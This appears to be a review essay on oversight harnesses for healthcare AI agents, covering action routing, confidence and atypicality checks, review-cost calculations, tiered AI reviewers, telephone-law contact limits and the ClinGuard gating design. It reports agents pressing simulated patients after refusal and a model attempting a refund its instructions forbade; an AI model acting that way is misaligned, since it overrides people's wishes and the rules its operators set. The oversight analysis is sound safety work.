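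Pass rates for carrying out tasks in that benchmark ranged from 58% to 98%. The booking agent that Hasan and colleagues tested completed 91.8% of its scenarios. If 98% held in practice, a health system with 1,000 such requests a day would have 20 failures a day, or about 7,300 a year. Many would be trivial, but someone would still have to find and call back a lot of patients. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) argues that success in a simulated workflow supports claims only about the episodes tested, so the actual rate might be quite different.

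In χ-Bench's care-management jobs, agents phoned simulated patients to offer a support programme. In 337 failed tries, about 15% of all care-management tries, the patient refused and the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. Real patients may hang up sooner. But this kind of outreach is operational under Singh and colleagues' definition, so their harness could let it run unreviewed, and a system that counted enrolments would record each of these calls as a success.

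### Three older cases of operational harm

The best evidence on severity comes from the three systems below, which predate today's agents and did not use a large language model or hold a conversation. They are relevant because each automated a decision about who gets care, or when, and staff had little reason to question any single result.

The first example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide extra help such as more nursing attention and easier access to appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in a 2019 paper in *Science* and estimated that tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients with risk scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th percentile.

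Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for need and did not use race. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Selecting by illness would have raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

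The study measured who missed out on help, but did not follow those patients to count the hospital stays or deaths that the help might have prevented. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but it fell on people who were sicker than others who were invited. A reviewer who saw the invitations one at a time would probably have approved nearly all of them, since the people invited were generally ill and likely to benefit. Finding the fault required comparing everyone invited with everyone left out.

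The second case concerns waiting at clinics, which often book two patients into one slot because some people don't turn up. Scheduling software can predict who is likely to miss an appointment and put those patients in or just after the double-booked slots, which reduces the total of waiting, idle time and overtime. But patients with poor attendance records who do turn up are more likely to find someone else in the same slot.

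In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Michele Samorani and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher rate of missed appointments. They calculated that state-of-the-art scheduling would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. They then had the software minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest, which removed the gap at nearly the same cost to the clinic. Methods that ignored race did not achieve both results.

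The study computed these waits, so it doesn't show how patients fared in the clinic. A longer wait is also a milder harm than a missed place in a care programme. Although the study did not test this, the harm could grow if longer waits discourage people from coming back, because another missed visit would raise their predicted risk and lead to more double-booked slots.

The third case caused direct injury. In October 2020 the Veterans Affairs medical centre in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new electronic health record made by Cerner. Orders that the software could not match to a destination went into what the department's inspector general called an "unknown queue". The clinician who placed the order got no warning, and the clinic or laboratory that should have acted on it never received it. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for specialist visits,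 tests and other services.

The inspector general's 2022 report documented 149 adverse events among patients. In one, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but the order went into the queue and nobody booked the visit. Weeks later the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was admitted to hospital.

That is about one identified adverse event for every 74 lost orders. An auditor who checked 50 orders could easily have found no harm and concluded that delivery errors were mild. The clinical decisions behind the orders may all have been sound. The failure was in delivery, which Singh and colleagues classify as operational. A harness that approved each order as it left the clinician's screen would not have caught the failure, because catching it required checking that the order had arrived.

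These cases show that automating actions classed as operational can do serious harm, but not how often it does, because researchers and inspectors study systems that seem to have a problem.

### Incidents with current systems

Published accounts of patients harmed by today's booking or phone agents are scarce. A British case from 2025 comes close, although it involved software that summarises documents rather than an agent. *Fortune* reported that July that a London patient had been invited to diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. An AI tool had added a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes to a summary in his medical record. According to the health service, a staff member spotted the mistake but then saved the wrong version. No physical harm was reported.

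The invitation was a correct operational action given the record, so any harness that checked it against the list of diagnoses would have approved it. A human reviewer was also involved, so the case is a poor argument for adding a person to every step.

The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that current agents are safe. A wrong drug dose can cause a sudden illness that someone investigates, but when a patient misses an appointment because a reminder never went out, the clinic will probably just record that the patient failed to attend. At Spokane it took months to discover the missing orders, even though clinicians had written every one and some patients were waiting for a call. Vendors hold the call recordings and logs that might reveal similar problems, but have commercial reasons to keep them private.

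### The comparison with human staff

Supporters of these agents can fairly reply that the existing system already loses many patients before they are seen. In 2018 Malhar Patel and colleagues analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule referrals from primary care to specialists in a large American health system. Only 34.8% ended in a documented, completed appointment. Some of the other patients will have recovered, changed their minds or gone elsewhere, so the error rate is far below 65%, but there is still plenty of room for improvement.

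Abnormal test results also sometimes fail to reach patients. In 2009 Lawrence Casalino and colleagues reviewed patient records at 23 primary care practices and looked for abnormal results that the patient needed to know about. In 7.1% of cases they found no sign that anyone had told the patient. The rate ranged from zero at some practices to 26% at the worst.

An agent that fails in 5% of cases might therefore be an improvement. The benchmarks can't settle this because they lack a proper human comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established a strong human baseline on all 75 jobs. A tired clerk with 40 open cases might do worse than the headline 28%, particularly under a rule that fails the whole job for one omission.

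A fair comparison has to count the calls that nobody makes as well as the calls that go wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital. Staff have time to reach 600 and mishandle 2% of those calls, so 400 patients get no call and 12 get a bad one. An agent reaches 900 and mishandles 5%, so 100 get no call and 45 get a bad one. If a bad call does k times as much harm as no call, the totals are

staff: 400 + 12k  agent: 100 + 45k

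The agent does less harm as long as k is below about 9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the disagreement is about the size of k. If a bad call usually means a garbled message that the patient ignores, k is near 1 and the agent clearly does less harm. If bad calls often reassure people who should go to an emergency department, k could be well above 9, and the agent would do more harm despite its greater reach.

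This reasoning supports letting an agent make calls that nobody would otherwise make. It is weaker where the agent replaces a clerk who rarely failed to make them. A hospital would need its own figures for both, and few hospitals measure how often their staff fail to call.

### Many errors with one cause

Even if an agent and a group of clerks make the same number of mistakes in a year, the mistakes may be distributed very differently. Clerks make mostly unrelated mistakes, such as misreading a date, dialing a wrong number or going home with two calls left to make. An agent applies the same model, instructions and data to every patient, so a fault in any of the three can affect every patient in the same situation.

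Probability theory gives a measure of the difference. Suppose there are N actions, each with an error probability p, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance in the total number of errors is

Var = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 1%, the expected total is 100 errors, however correlated the errors are. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 100. At the extreme, if all the actions share one fault, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 10,000, so a pilot would most likely reveal no problem.

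A clinic can usually squeeze in the patients from ten misplaced bookings in a week, but not from 3,000. Correlated errors may also affect the same patients repeatedly, such as those whom a cost-based score underrates each time the software runs. Colleagues also find consistent mistakes harder to notice than unusual ones, because consistent mistakes look like normal work.

When a clinic moves, for example, a receptionist who forgets may send some patients to the old building until a colleague corrects the mistake, but an agent whose data still have the old address sends every patient it books there. *EnvOS* (2026) tests this by changing a clinic's location during a booking task. It compares agents that get no further information with agents that are reminded to check the source and agents that are told the new location. In the planned comparison, what the agents were told made a significant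 difference to how often they completed the whole booking correctly.

Human errors can share a cause too. The practices in Casalino's study that failed to report a quarter of abnormal results presumably had bad procedures rather than unusually forgetful staff. The Spokane failure came from ordinary software. Agents widen the problem because one vendor may serve hundreds of clinics with the same model, and an update can change the agents at all of those clinics overnight.

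Shared faults are often easier to repair, however. The maker of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and this cut the measured bias by 84%. Retraining thousands of clerks to make fairer choices would take years, and the results would be less certain. Staff can also use an agent's log to find every patient whom a fault affected, while a clerk who forgets a call seldom leaves a record of it. The harm therefore depends largely on how quickly someone notices the fault. In Spokane, each extra month meant well over 1,000 more lost orders.

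## Deciding whether an action runs, waits or stops

A health system's agent may propose thousands of actions a day, and the harness has to sort each one before anyone knows whether it is a mistake. Singh and colleagues describe this sorting in prose. Writing it as an algorithm makes it easier to follow and exposes a gap.

### Four checks and three routes

The proposed harness has four components. The first estimates how confident the agent is in its proposed action. The second looks for patients unlike those in the agent's training data. The third applies a risk threshold, a level of possible harm above which a clinician must decide, however confident the agent is. Examples of decisions above the threshold are starting a drug at a high dose, any decision about a patient with an active acute problem, and anything that conflicts with a preference in the patient's record. Clinical and regulatory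 requirements set this threshold, and the agent's training cannot change it. The fourth component enforces rules on contact and consent, such as how often and at what hours the agent may phone.

The harness uses these checks and the action's label, clinical or operational, to pick one of three routes. Under autonomous execution, the action runs at once. Under review with default, a clinician sees the proposed action, which goes ahead if the clinician doesn't respond in time. When a clinician decision is required, the action waits until a clinician has looked at the case.

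```
route(action, patient):
    if action is operational and contact or consent rules forbid it:
        return BLOCK
    if action is in a category reserved for people
       or risk is above the threshold
       or confidence is low
       or patient is atypical:
        return CLINICIAN DECISION REQUIRED
    if confidence is moderate
       or (action is clinical and risk is near the threshold):
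        return REVIEW WITH DEFAULT
    if action is operational:
        return AUTONOMOUS EXECUTION
    return ???    # clinical, low risk, confident, typical patient
```

The strictest tests come first, so one warning sign is enough to hold back an action, however many reassuring signs there are. A refill reminder for a typical patient at ten in the morning passes every test and goes out. At ten at night, the contact rules would block it. Singh and colleagues don't name an outcome for breaking these rules, but they call them non-negotiable, so BLOCK is the natural reading. A standard increase in a blood pressure drug gets review with default, where a busy clinician's silence counts as agreement. Starting a drug the patient has never taken waits for a decision.

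The rules don't cover the case in the last line. Suppose the agent is confident that a stable, typical patient is due a routine cholesterol test. Ordering a test is a clinical action, so the agent can't do it autonomously. Review with default doesn't apply either, because it covers clinical actions near the risk threshold and actions with moderate confidence. Nothing about the case requires a clinician's decision. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues predict that some clinical actions will run autonomously, a small share at first that grows with the agent's track record. If so, this case falls under autonomous execution, and the rule that only operational actions run alone no longer holds. A hospital that buys such a harness because it expects clinical actions always to go to a person should find out how the vendor handles this case.

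The design also doesn't give numbers for "low", "moderate" or "near". That is reasonable in an abstract specification, but these cutoffs determine how much the agent does alone, and clinicians have views on who should choose them. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American prescribers, mostly from one university-associated hospital system, about AI that prescribes drugs. Of these, 67.4% would not permit it unless low-confidence cases were handed to a clinician, and only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the cutoff. Prescribers might be more relaxed about reminders, which the survey didn't cover.

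### Why confidence is not enough

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the actions an agent rates at 90% confidence turn out to be right. Because calibration is an average over many cases, an agent can be well calibrated overall and still often be wrong for a particular group of patients.

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Confidence* that, among image and language model predictions with similar confidence, those for unusual inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They also proved a version of this result for logistic regression on normally distributed data, where overconfidence grows as inputs become more unusual and the effect is stronger when training data is scarcer. An agent can therefore have high confidence in an action for a kind of patient that was rare in its training data, and a harness that checked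 only confidence would let the action run.

The two checks also call for different responses. If confidence is low but the patient is typical, clinicians would probably disagree about the case too. For a case like that, 71.0% of the prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey wanted the software to list the competing options. When confidence was low because the software had data on too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the list, and 46.9% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation.

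One way to estimate confidence is to train several models and measure how far they disagree. Suppose five models estimate the chance that a follow-up visit can safely wait. If all five estimates are 70%, the case is uncertain but the models agree about it. If three estimates are 95% and the others are 35% and 30%, the average is still 70%, but the answer depends heavily on which model the hospital uses. The variance of the estimates is zero in the first case and large in the second. This method can miss errors, however, because models trained on the same records can all agree and all be wrong about a patient whom those records don't cover.

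Distance from the training data addresses that directly. A simple version takes each feature of the patient, such as age or kidney function, and counts how many standard deviations it lies from the training average:

d² = Σ ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its average and standard deviation in the training data. A 35-year-old in a programme where the average age is 68 and the standard deviation is 11 scores 9 on age alone. Because this version treats features separately, it misses odd combinations of ordinary values. For example, few patients are both 35 and on dialysis, though plenty are one or the other. Unusual combinations of illnesses are among the cases Singh and colleagues most want to catch. Measuring the distance to the most similar patients in the training data would detect these combinations better.

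To measure how atypical a prompt is for a language model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to the prompt. A booking agent that used this measure could mistake unusual wording for an unusual patient. A routine request full of misspellings might look atypical, while a fluent message about a rare condition might not.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the combined approach on chest X-rays in *CRC-Router*. They trained five models to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. For each finding, a small network estimated the chance of error from the models' average prediction, several measures of uncertainty and a distance score. They then chose the cutoff on separate data so that no more than 5% of all cases should be both accepted and wrong.

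| Routing method | Cases accepted without review | Accepted and wrong | Findings within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 9.2% | 4 of 14 |
| Confidence alone | 91.0% | 4.5% | 7 of 14 |
| Combined signals | 91.3% | 3.9% | 13 of 14 |

The average improves only a little over confidence alone, but far more findings stay within the limit. Removing the disagreement measure cut the share of cases the system could accept by 3.1 percentage points, and removing the distance score cut it by 1.3. Li and colleagues also added the router to an existing X-ray agent that had been deciding for itself what to escalate. On a second set of images, the agent alone accepted wrong findings in 20.9% of cases. With the router, this fell to 4.6%, and the agent accepted slightly more cases. This is good evidence for putting the routing decision outside the agent, although it all comes from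 stored images with known labels. A booking agent would have much less data to calibrate on, because it rarely finds out whether a visit could safely have waited.

The 5% guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but clinics change over time. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a confidence cutoff is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if no band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate than the cases above it. In the paper's tests, which included hospital triage records, this condition roughly held when the uncertainty came from missing data but failed when the data changed over time. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past observations did no better than holding back cases at random. Measuring disagreement between models helped but didn't fully fix the problem. After a clinic moves, a score based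 on past observations would still be high for an agent with thousands of successful bookings at the old address.

### Patients who stall

Singh and colleagues add one more trigger, for patients who have stopped improving, and define three kinds of stall. In a progress stall, the patient has not improved meaningfully by a deadline, which they suggest starting at 8 weeks for high blood pressure and 16 weeks for type 2 diabetes. A meaningful improvement is a fall of at least 15 mmHg in systolic pressure or one percentage point in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. In an intermediate stall, the patient improved but then stopped before reaching the next milestone. In a regression stall, the patient reached the target but later lost control for longer than a set recovery period. The harness can detect all three using only the dates and readings already in the record.

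Any stall in a patient's readings triggers both more outreach without human review and a priority referral to a clinician. Doing both makes sense because the cause can't be determined from the readings alone. The drug may be too weak, which only a clinician can fix, or the patient may not be taking it, which might come out in a phone call. Waiting to find out which would add weeks to a delay that is already too long.

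The stall rule lets outreach run unreviewed, but the same design sends outreach to a clinician when a patient is atypical, which includes having an "unusual response trajectory". Some stalled patients will fit that description, and Singh and colleagues don't say which rule takes precedence for them. More outreach can also become a nuisance. They suggest that the agent could lose a little reward for every week a patient stays stalled, and their simulation barely penalizes it for a call, so an agent trained this way would tend to phone as often as the rules allow. The limit on calls would then be the patient's main protection. They acknowledge that live trials are needed to find out whether responding to stalls speeds up control.

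### What a review is worth

The routes treat risk and confidence as separate tests, but the two combine in a simple way. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and H the harm if a wrong action goes through. Reviewers miss some errors, so let m be the share they miss. Let C be the cost of a review, including the harm done by waiting for it. The expected costs are

run without review: pH
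review first: pmH + C

Review is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p(1 − m)H > C

The left side is the harm that a review can be expected to prevent. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, the machine should decline when the probability of its best guess is no higher than 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Chow's rule is the special case in which H is 1 and declining always avoids the error. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same logic to systems that pay to consult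 an expert, where asking is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. We assume a review costs $3 in staff time and delay, reviewers miss 20% of errors, and the hospital is willing to put a dollar value on harm.

| Proposed action | Chance of error (p) | Harm if wrong (H) | Harm a review prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
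| Reminder for a yearly check | 1% | $20 | $0.16 | Run |
| Reminder to fast, sent to a patient on insulin | 1% | $5,000 | $40 | Review |
| Yearly check postponed by three weeks | 5% | $50 | $2 | Run |
| Heart failure follow-up postponed by three weeks | 5% | $1,500 | $60 | Review |

All four actions are operational under Singh and colleagues' definition. The two reminders have the same chance of error, as do the two postponements, so only H, not the label or the agent's confidence, explains why one of each pair should go to a person. The $1,500 for the heart failure visit stands for a one in ten chance that a wrong postponement leads to a $15,000 hospital stay.

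Solving the same rule for confidence gives the minimum an agent needs before it may act alone. Under these assumptions, that is about 81% for the plain reminder, 92.5% for the yearly check and 99.75% for the heart failure visit. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating clinical work, also varies the cutoff with the stakes. It suggests starting defaults for each hospital to tune: a baseline of 0.9, 0.95 or above for irreversible or urgent actions, and a lower cutoff for administrative drafts. Raising the cutoff with the stakes is right, but when a review costs $3, a cutoff of 0.95 suits an error that costs about $75 and would be far too lenient for many irreversible harms.

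The cost of waiting can reverse the answer. Suppose a patient leaves hospital on a Friday, the first call should happen within 48 hours, and nobody reviews proposals until Monday. If missing that window causes $100 of expected harm, C rises to $103, and an action should run even if a review would prevent $60 of harm.

The right decision depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. If they approve almost everything, so that m reaches 96%, reviewing the heart failure postponement prevents only $3 of harm, which is less than the review costs. Letting the postponement run without review still carries an expected harm of $75, so the comparison should also include stopping it. If refusing the later date and offering an earlier slot causes the patient $20 of inconvenience, stopping the postponement is clearly the best option.

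Reviewers also block actions that were fine, which adds a term to the right side:

p(1 − m)H > C + (1 − p)fG

Here f is the share of good actions that reviewers wrongly stop, and G is the harm of stopping one. Both m and f change through the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% to 28%. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent record and defers only when the expert is more likely than the model to be right at that moment. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed versions that ignored time.

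A harness should also keep a fixed risk threshold, because the cost rule lets any action run if p is small enough, however harmful a mistake would be. For an action with H = $30,000 and an error rate of 0.01%, a review prevents $2.40 of harm on average, so the action runs. But to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is that low, a hospital would need about 30,000 such actions in a row without an error. Few hospitals could collect that many for one kind of decision, so it is safer to send these actions to a person, whatever confidence the agent reports. The rule also applies to each action separately, so it doesn't account for a fault that affects thousands of bookings at once.

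### The 70% estimate and the simulation

Singh and colleagues estimate that at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach would run without review, but the estimate is untested and they don't show how they arrived at it. The review workload would also vary widely within that range. If an agent proposes 2,000 routine actions a day and each review takes two minutes, staff would spend 20 hours a day on reviews if 70% of the actions ran without review, and a little over 3 hours if 95% did.

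The share of actions that ran also does not measure safety by itself, because any harness can reach 70% if its owner loosens the cutoffs. A useful report would give both that share and the share that ran and were wrong, as Li and colleagues did for X-rays.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to test how an agent should learn from the records of clinicians who vary in skill. The simulation did not include the harness. They created groups of 2,000 synthetic patients and three types of clinician. Half the patients had clinicians who were slow to step up treatment, 30% had more active clinicians, and 20% had active clinicians who also used a lot of outreach. The learning method scored each type of clinician by their patients' results and gave more weight to records from the higher-scoring types.

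| Training setup | Diabetes under control | Blood pressure under control |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians' own habits | 27% | 14% |
| Equal weights, reward for each milestone | 16% | 14% |
| Skill-based weights, reward for each milestone | 17% | 12% |
| Skill-based weights, reward for the final result only | 42% | 18% |

The 15-point gain in diabetes control is the difference between the first and last rows. Singh and colleagues credit the skill-based weights, but they report no setup that combines equal weights with a reward for the final result, so the change of reward could account for much of the gain. With milestone rewards, which their framework recommends, the weights made almost no difference. The highest-scoring clinicians also used outreach most, so the agent may have learned mainly to do more outreach, which is nearly free and always harmless in the simulation.

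### AI reviewers ahead of people

A human review at $3 is too expensive for most reminders, but a review by another AI model might cost a fraction of a cent. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of AI reviewers modelled on how a nurse refers a case to a physician and the physician to a specialist. One model reads the case and chooses suitable reviewers, such as a pharmacist or cardiologist. Another assigns them to three tiers, with up to three reviewers in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each reviewer is a language model that returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

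A case is a candidate for the next tier if any reviewer recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it. The higher tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. The second tier accepted 85.0% of escalations from the first, and the third accepted 70.1% of those from the second. A final model then combines all the opinions, and the system can request human review. In Singh and colleagues' routing, by contrast, a warning sign always sends the case to a person, and no software can overrule that. The acceptance rates don't show whether the rejected escalations were false alarms or real dangers.

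Kim and colleagues report that their system beat the competing methods on four of five safety benchmarks. The largest gain was on medical prompts designed to provoke bad answers, where 58.3% of its responses were appropriate, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method. On a set of triage dilemmas, it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. The triage test measures whether a model can follow a given ethical principle when patients compete for care, so it is weak evidence that the system can spot an emergency in a phone call. None of the benchmarks tested an agent taking actions in a clinic.

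Removing the first tier hurt performance most, partly because it has three reviewers and the third tier has one. The measure is also confusing, since the paper defines lower scores on that benchmark as safer but treats higher ones as better. The finding is still plausible. If the first tier misses 20% of dangerous cases, the whole system can catch at most 80% of them, however good the specialists above it are. In a separate comparison, putting the strongest models in the first tier worked about as well as using them everywhere and cost less, which is the opposite of what a hospital would be doing if it saved money by using a cheap model for first screening.

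The system's pattern of escalating cases to people supports assessing risk separately from confidence. It escalated more often when the last reviewer was highly confident, because it tended to rate those cases as high or critical risk. A harness that escalated only on low confidence would have let many of them through.

In the cost rule, AI review makes C very small. The full set of reviewers cost about a tenth of a cent per case with one of the cheaper models, so checking even the plain reminder would be worthwhile if the reviewers caught a reasonable share of errors. The full review took about 19 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a queue of text messages but too slow for a live call. The value of m is more uncertain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers built on the same underlying model may make correlated errors, which Ghanem's covariance term measures.

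They also had six doctors judge 20 triage scenarios and then review how the system handled them. With the doctors' feedback, the system got 12 right (60%), up from 8 (40%), while the doctors on their own averaged 51.8%. The result changed in four scenarios, each time for the better, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not at all on whether the system had correctly identified and handled the safety risks (−0.10). A hospital that asks its clinicians to set a risk threshold may get very different answers depending on whom it asks.

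## Enforcing limits outside the model

Checking whether an agent has already phoned a patient three times this week takes no clinical judgment, unlike setting a risk threshold, on which clinicians may disagree. Singh and colleagues have the harness enforce limits of this kind as hard constraints, so the agent can't exceed them to earn more reward.

The alternative is to write the limits into the agent's instructions and trust a capable model to follow them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. Many of the rules concerned the order of steps, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. When the rules were only in the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. In one test, a customer who had paid by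 credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, and Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions forbade this.

Kamath and colleagues then added a program that records every tool call and checks whether each new call would break a rule, given the earlier ones, before it runs. If so, the model has to propose something else. Conformance rose to 100% for both models. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones probably follow instructions better, but the 100% doesn't depend on the model. Open-weight models, which averaged 38% without the program, also reached 100% with it. They reached only 74% when a second language model acted as the guard instead.

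However, an agent can obey the rules and still not complete its task. About a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's tasks failed even with the program in place.

### Telephone law in numbers

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main American law on automated calls. Calls to a patient's mobile phone that use an AI voice therefore require the patient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption. This applies even if a live person on the call controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

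The consent requirement covers text messages only if an autodialer sends them, and the regulation defines an autodialer by its use of a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts patients from an appointment list probably isn't an autodialer.

Healthcare providers have an exemption of their own. The regulation, in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, sets these conditions for calling or texting a patient's mobile phone without consent:

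| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Appointment reminders, pre-operative instructions, lab results, follow-up to prevent readmission and a few others; no marketing or billing |
| Frequency | One message a day and three a week per patient, counting calls and texts together |
| Length | Generally no more than one minute, or 160 characters |
| Number | Only the mobile number that the patient provided |
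| Cost | No charge to the patient, and no use of the patient's plan allowance |
| Opting out | An easy way to opt out in every message, with immediate effect |

Health calls to a home landline have the same daily and weekly limits.

These conditions suit a recorded reminder better than a conversation. An agent that asks a patient about pain, medicines and transport after a hospital stay usually needs more than a minute, so the hospital should have consent before it calls. With consent, the regulation sets no weekly maximum for calls to a mobile phone. In a 2015 order, the FCC also treated giving a provider a phone number as consent to health calls within the scope of that consent. For many patients, a limit of three calls a week would be the hospital's own choice, although Singh and colleagues describe contact limits as a TCPA requirement.

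The same is true of calling hours. The federal window of 8 a.m. to 9 p.m., in the local time of the person called, covers only telephone solicitations, which are essentially sales calls, so it doesn't apply to appointment reminders. Most hospitals would still want to block a reminder call at 11 p.m. To do so, the harness needs the patient's actual location, because a mobile phone's area code may only show where its owner lived years ago.

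A simple version of the check for a voice call looks like this:

```
may_call(patient, call, now):
    if patient has opted out of this category of call:
        return BLOCK
    if the patient's local time is outside the hospital's hours:
        return BLOCK
    if there is no consent on file:
        if the call does not fit the healthcare exemption:
            return BLOCK
        if messages today >= 1 or messages this week >= 3:
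            return BLOCK
    add this call to the shared count
    return CONTINUE
```

All agents must share one count because the exemption limits the total number of messages from the provider. If separate agents for scheduling, prescriptions and surgery preparation each allowed three messages a week, a patient could get nine a week. The software must also check the count and increase it in one step. Otherwise, two agents checking at the same moment could both find two earlier messages and each send another, for a total of four.

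Consent is harder to code because the law keeps changing. In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule that a patient's opt-out from one kind of automated message would stop all automated messages from that caller. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) postponed this requirement a second time, to January 2027, and the agency replaced it before it took effect. Since November 25, 2026, a caller may treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026).

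Under the new rule, a harness needs to record a patient's consent separately for each category of message, rather than as a single yes or no. Software written for the 2024 rule would stop appointment reminders to someone who only wanted to end billing texts. With separate categories, a patient can keep getting texts they opted out of if someone has put a message in the wrong category. The FCC is also considering shortening the deadline for acting on most opt-outs, which is currently ten business days.

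The new rule also makes opt-outs easier for software to recognise. Previously, a text reply counted if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to stop. Callers may now specify how people must opt out, such as by a key press, a website or one of seven words including "stop" and "cancel", as long as they disclose the method in each message. They then needn't honour requests made in other ways, according to Mintz's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Framework And Seeks Comment* (2026). A hospital that does this could lawfully keep messaging a patient who texts back "no more of these please". A language model would easily recognise that reply as an opt-out, so a hospital with an agent has little excuse for ignoring it.

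### One transaction through ClinGuard

Enforcing contact rules takes little more than a counter, a clock and a consent record. Much other operational work depends on whether the right documents exist, whether steps happen in the right order and who has to sign. *ClinGuard*, which a team at Duke University published in October 2026, is a detailed design for checking these conditions. The team ran a proof of concept on stored and synthetic patient records, never in live care. Three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the approach.

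The main example is a patient ready to leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing care and rehabilitation. Someone has to put together a packet of records, send it to suitable facilities and follow up on replies while the patient still occupies a hospital bed.

In the example, a discharge order opens the transaction at 14:02:11. Thirty-four seconds later, the software takes a snapshot of the patient's record, including the medication list, the latest kidney test and the discharge documents. It also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if any of the data change. The agent uses the snapshot to propose the next step, which is to send the referral packet. It submits the proposal as a structured request and has no permission to send anything itself.

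Freezing the data means the agent and the checker work from the same facts. If a new test result arrives between the proposal and the check, the software can detect that the proposal is based on an old snapshot. An investigator can also see later what data the system had at the time.

The proposal then goes through five gates in order, stopping at the first one it fails:

1. **Scope and privacy:** whether the agent may see these data and take this kind of action.
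2. **Evidence:** whether every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. **Pathway and policy:** whether the prerequisites are in place and the hospital's rules allow this step now.
4. **Completeness:** whether the plan has everything it needs and is consistent.
5. **Risk and accountability:** how risky the action is, who is responsible for it and who must sign.

This proposal fails the third gate because the snapshot doesn't include the Preadmission Screening and Resident Review form. Federal rules require this screening for serious mental illness or intellectual disability before a Medicaid-certified nursing home admits a patient. The software returns the proposal to the agent with the verdict "revise" and an instruction to obtain and attach the form. It also drafts a task for staff to complete the form.

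The other possible verdicts are "approve", "veto" for a prohibited step, and "escalate", which sends the case to a person. A veto normally comes with an escalation, so that a person still sees the blocked step.

Once the form is attached and all the gates pass, the agent can send the packet without review if the hospital has given it that level of permission. A case manager must still confirm the choice of facility, because each option can have a drawback. In the example, one facility is close to the patient's family, but nobody has verified that it can provide the necessary care. The other can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the insurer's network.

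Each approval covers one exact action. The checking software signs a hash of the packet and its destination, then passes the signed approval to a connector, a small program with only the permissions needed for that type of action. A connector for referrals, for example, can't order a drug. If the packet changes after approval, the hash no longer matches and the connector won't send it. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

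After the packet goes out, the case stays open until the facility accepts or declines, or staff record another outcome. If the facility hasn't acknowledged the packet within four hours, the software alerts a case manager. A check like this might have caught the lost orders in Spokane.

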